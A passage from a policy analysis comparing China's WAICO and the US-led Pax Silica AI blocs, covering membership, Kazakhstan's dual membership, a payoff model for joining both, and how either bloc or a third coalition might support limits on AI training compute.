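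Compute is harder still for China to share. At WAICO's first summit, held in Beijing by mid-November, an Iranian foreign ministry official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power for all countries (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Chinese companies do not have enough chips for themselves, so WAICO can offer standards, training courses and models much sooner than data centres.

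*The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, notes that no G7 or EU country was among WAICO's founders, but argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without having any authority over them. A contributor to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, published by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, is more sceptical, calling China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far, and worries about Serbia's decision to join. On limits on compute, the sceptics have the better case at present, because a standards body with no inspectors could not police a training threshold.

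### Who belongs to which

WAICO began with 29 signatories. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November WAICO had 38. China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (in Italian). The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster's site Vesti.ru. The agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru, though that may be only the date of the Russian decree.

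| State | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Joined January 2026; signed the November pledge | Not known to be a member in August 2026 |
| Qatar | Joined by 25 January 2026; signed the November pledge | Not known to be a member in August 2026 |
| India | Joined February 2026; signed the November pledge | Not known to be a member in August 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Unconfirmed; did not sign the November pledge | Unconfirmed |
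| Russia | Not a member | Founding member, 16 July 2026; accepted the agreement in November |

The date for Qatar comes from the references in an encyclopedia entry, *Pax Silica*, so Qatar joined on or before that day. Saudi Arabia is the hardest to place. Nine of the partners signed in November and many did not, so Saudi Arabia's absence from the signatories proves little.

The other rows fit the states' existing disputes. Iran is in WAICO, and the UAE earned its improved export status partly by helping the United States in the war with Iran. India has two reasons for caution, since Pakistan was a founder and China leads the organisation. These would not rule out membership, because India already belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with both countries.

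### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai for the launch and praised China's leadership. In August, The Times of Central Asia described Kazakhstan as the only country known to be in both. By then, maps of a "new Cold War" over AI were spreading online, with Pax Silica's signatories in blue and WAICO's in red, according to Азаттык Азия's Russian-language *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026).

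On 14 August Reuters reported on an undated draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington in June. *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) summarises the report. In the draft, American officials urged governments to "choose deliberately" and warned that members of Pax Silica could not take part in competing initiatives whose requirements conflicted with its own. A US official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways".

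The condition about conflicting requirements is loose enough that Kazakhstan could argue WAICO's work on standards and open-source software requires nothing that Pax Silica forbids. That argument would be harder to make if WAICO set security standards for data centres that differed from American ones, or asked members to buy Chinese equipment.

It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter. Kazakh and Uzbek officials showed little interest in complying after its contents became public, according to bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat*. Uzbekistan has signed only the Chinese agreement but wants more American cooperation on AI. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* still listed Kazakhstan as a WAICO member in November, and Tokayev made his offer to Russian companies later that month.

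Freedom Holding's order for Nvidia servers, which probably needs a US licence, may be the better test of whether Washington will make countries choose between the blocs. If Washington approves the shipment while Kazakhstan stays in WAICO, other governments will conclude that they can belong to both blocs.

#### When belonging to both pays

A simple calculation shows why some states would try to join both blocs and others would not. Let A be the value a state gets from the American side, C the value it gets from the Chinese side, and p the probability that Washington cuts it off for joining both. Suppose a state that is cut off keeps the Chinese benefits.

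Pax Silica alone = A

both = (1 − p) × A + C

A state does better by joining both blocs than by joining only the American one if the Chinese benefits are worth more than the American benefits multiplied by the chance of losing them as punishment. If the American benefits are worth ten times the Chinese ones, the state gains by joining both as long as it thinks the chance of punishment is below 10 per cent.

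The chips promised to Qatar are so valuable that even a small risk of losing them would outweigh anything WAICO offers. Kazakhstan has no comparable approval to lose. It also has more reason to join than the list of WAICO's functions suggests, because it shares long borders with China and Russia and would face consequences for turning them both down.

Washington can maintain exclusivity by raising p or A. A leaked draft that officials may never have sent does little to raise p. Raising A means promising more chips, which would make a compute regime harder to enforce, since inspectors would later have to find every chip sent to win a government's loyalty.

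### Two blocs and one compute agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit training, the blocs could help them bring in other countries. Each power would recruit the governments it already deals with. The United States would approach the Gulf states and India, and China would approach Russia, which American sanctions can now do little to influence. Coverage would be wide because Pax Silica includes Japan, South Korea and the EU, which control essential parts of chip production, and China is the only plausible supplier for a Russian programme.

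The NPT is a precedent for cooperation between rival blocs. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Each then tried to persuade its own allies to join. West Germany was reluctant, but signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975. The US-Soviet agreement became possible after Washington dropped a plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear force, which Moscow had seen as a step towards a German bomb.

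By 1967, neither superpower was still offering its allies a share in the weapons that the treaty restricted. Today the United States rewards countries that take its side by offering them compute, which a compute agreement would restrict. To follow the 1967 example, it would have to stop using chips to compete with China for members, or count the chips it had already supplied and persuade their owners to accept inspection.

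Competition for members would also weaken enforcement once a cap was in place. If the United States and China had both signed one and a Gulf data centre broke it, Washington would be responsible for punishing the host. But if Washington cut off chips, the host could seek better terms from Beijing, which would gain a rich partner by being lenient. China would face the same problem if Russia broke the cap, because Russia could turn to Washington. Each power would want the limits enforced in general but would be tempted to excuse its own members, and a host that understood this could ask for a larger quota or fewer inspections in return for staying.

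A Gulf state's threat to leave the American side is weak as long as China has few chips to sell, because the state would lose most of its future supply. The threat would become credible if Chinese production caught up. This gives Washington a reason to seek common enforcement rules early, while its bargaining position is stronger.

The two blocs' commitments could also hinder inspections. Signatories of the November pledge promised to protect AI infrastructure from hostile access, and American officials would have China in mind. Even if Washington waived G42's security terms for Chinese inspectors, the UAE would want a written exception to the pledge before admitting them.

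The blocs could ease their competition by admitting each other's members. UA.News, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that in November China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO in an article for the People's Daily. China gave up nothing by making the offer, and Trump, who opposes "globalist regulation", is unlikely to accept. But it meant that China was welcoming dual membership while the United States discouraged it, which suits governments like Kazakhstan's. More realistically, the two governments could agree that belonging to either body does not prevent a country from joining a separate compute agreement.

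### A third group

Governments that dislike both blocs could cooperate with one another. A 2025 Oxford blueprint for multinational AI development describes this option, in which states other than the US and China work together to build or restrain advanced AI. Joint restraint would support a US-Chinese agreement on compute limits, while joint development would undercut it.

A group that wanted to build would have enough hardware on paper. About 18 per cent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, or roughly 3.1 million H100-equivalents. If the group could link a tenth of that in one cluster and run it at 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform

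310,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second.

A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take it about 47 days.

Getting control of that tenth would be the difficult part. The chips are spread over many sites, and American companies own many of them, so host governments cannot simply assign them to a joint project. Chips for a new cluster would have to come from Nvidia or another American supplier, so Washington could slow or stop the project by refusing export licences. The group could respond only if it included countries that make essential equipment, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but all three are already on the American side through Pax Silica or the EU.

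India would bring such a group engineers, a large market and a long history of staying out of other countries' alliances. The Gulf states would bring money, cheap power and large numbers of recent chips. The November limit on remote access would not stop an Indian or French developer from training a model in Abu Dhabi, but G42's unpublished security terms might. If G42 became an American company, the UAE would have less to contribute than its data centres suggest. Russia would be hard to include because European members would be breaking their own sanctions.

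A successful joint project would also be a third competitor at the frontier. Unless the coalition also signed the US-Chinese limit, its 310,000 chips would immediately make it the kind of outsider that Finke's short notice period is designed for. Its members could use this to demand votes that MIRI's November draft would deny them, and would have more bargaining power together than any of them would have alone. But they would have to be willing to stop building once they had won the votes.

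A group that wanted only to restrain AI would need far less. Its members could agree not to host training runs above a threshold, admit one another's inspectors and share records of large customers, without waiting for the United States and China to agree on anything. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, India would give up nothing now, since the largest model its government has backed probably took less than a twentieth of that to train. The Gulf states would give up little, since their AI income comes mainly from running models for others.

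Washington would be the most likely to object. American companies are due to get most of the chips in Abu Dhabi and Qatar, and they would not want a training limit there. A Gulf state that imposed one would risk losing its next chip approval. India, which buys its chips without a licence, could propose such a pact at less risk, but it would have to persuade the Gulf states to join, because a developer shut out of India would go there next.
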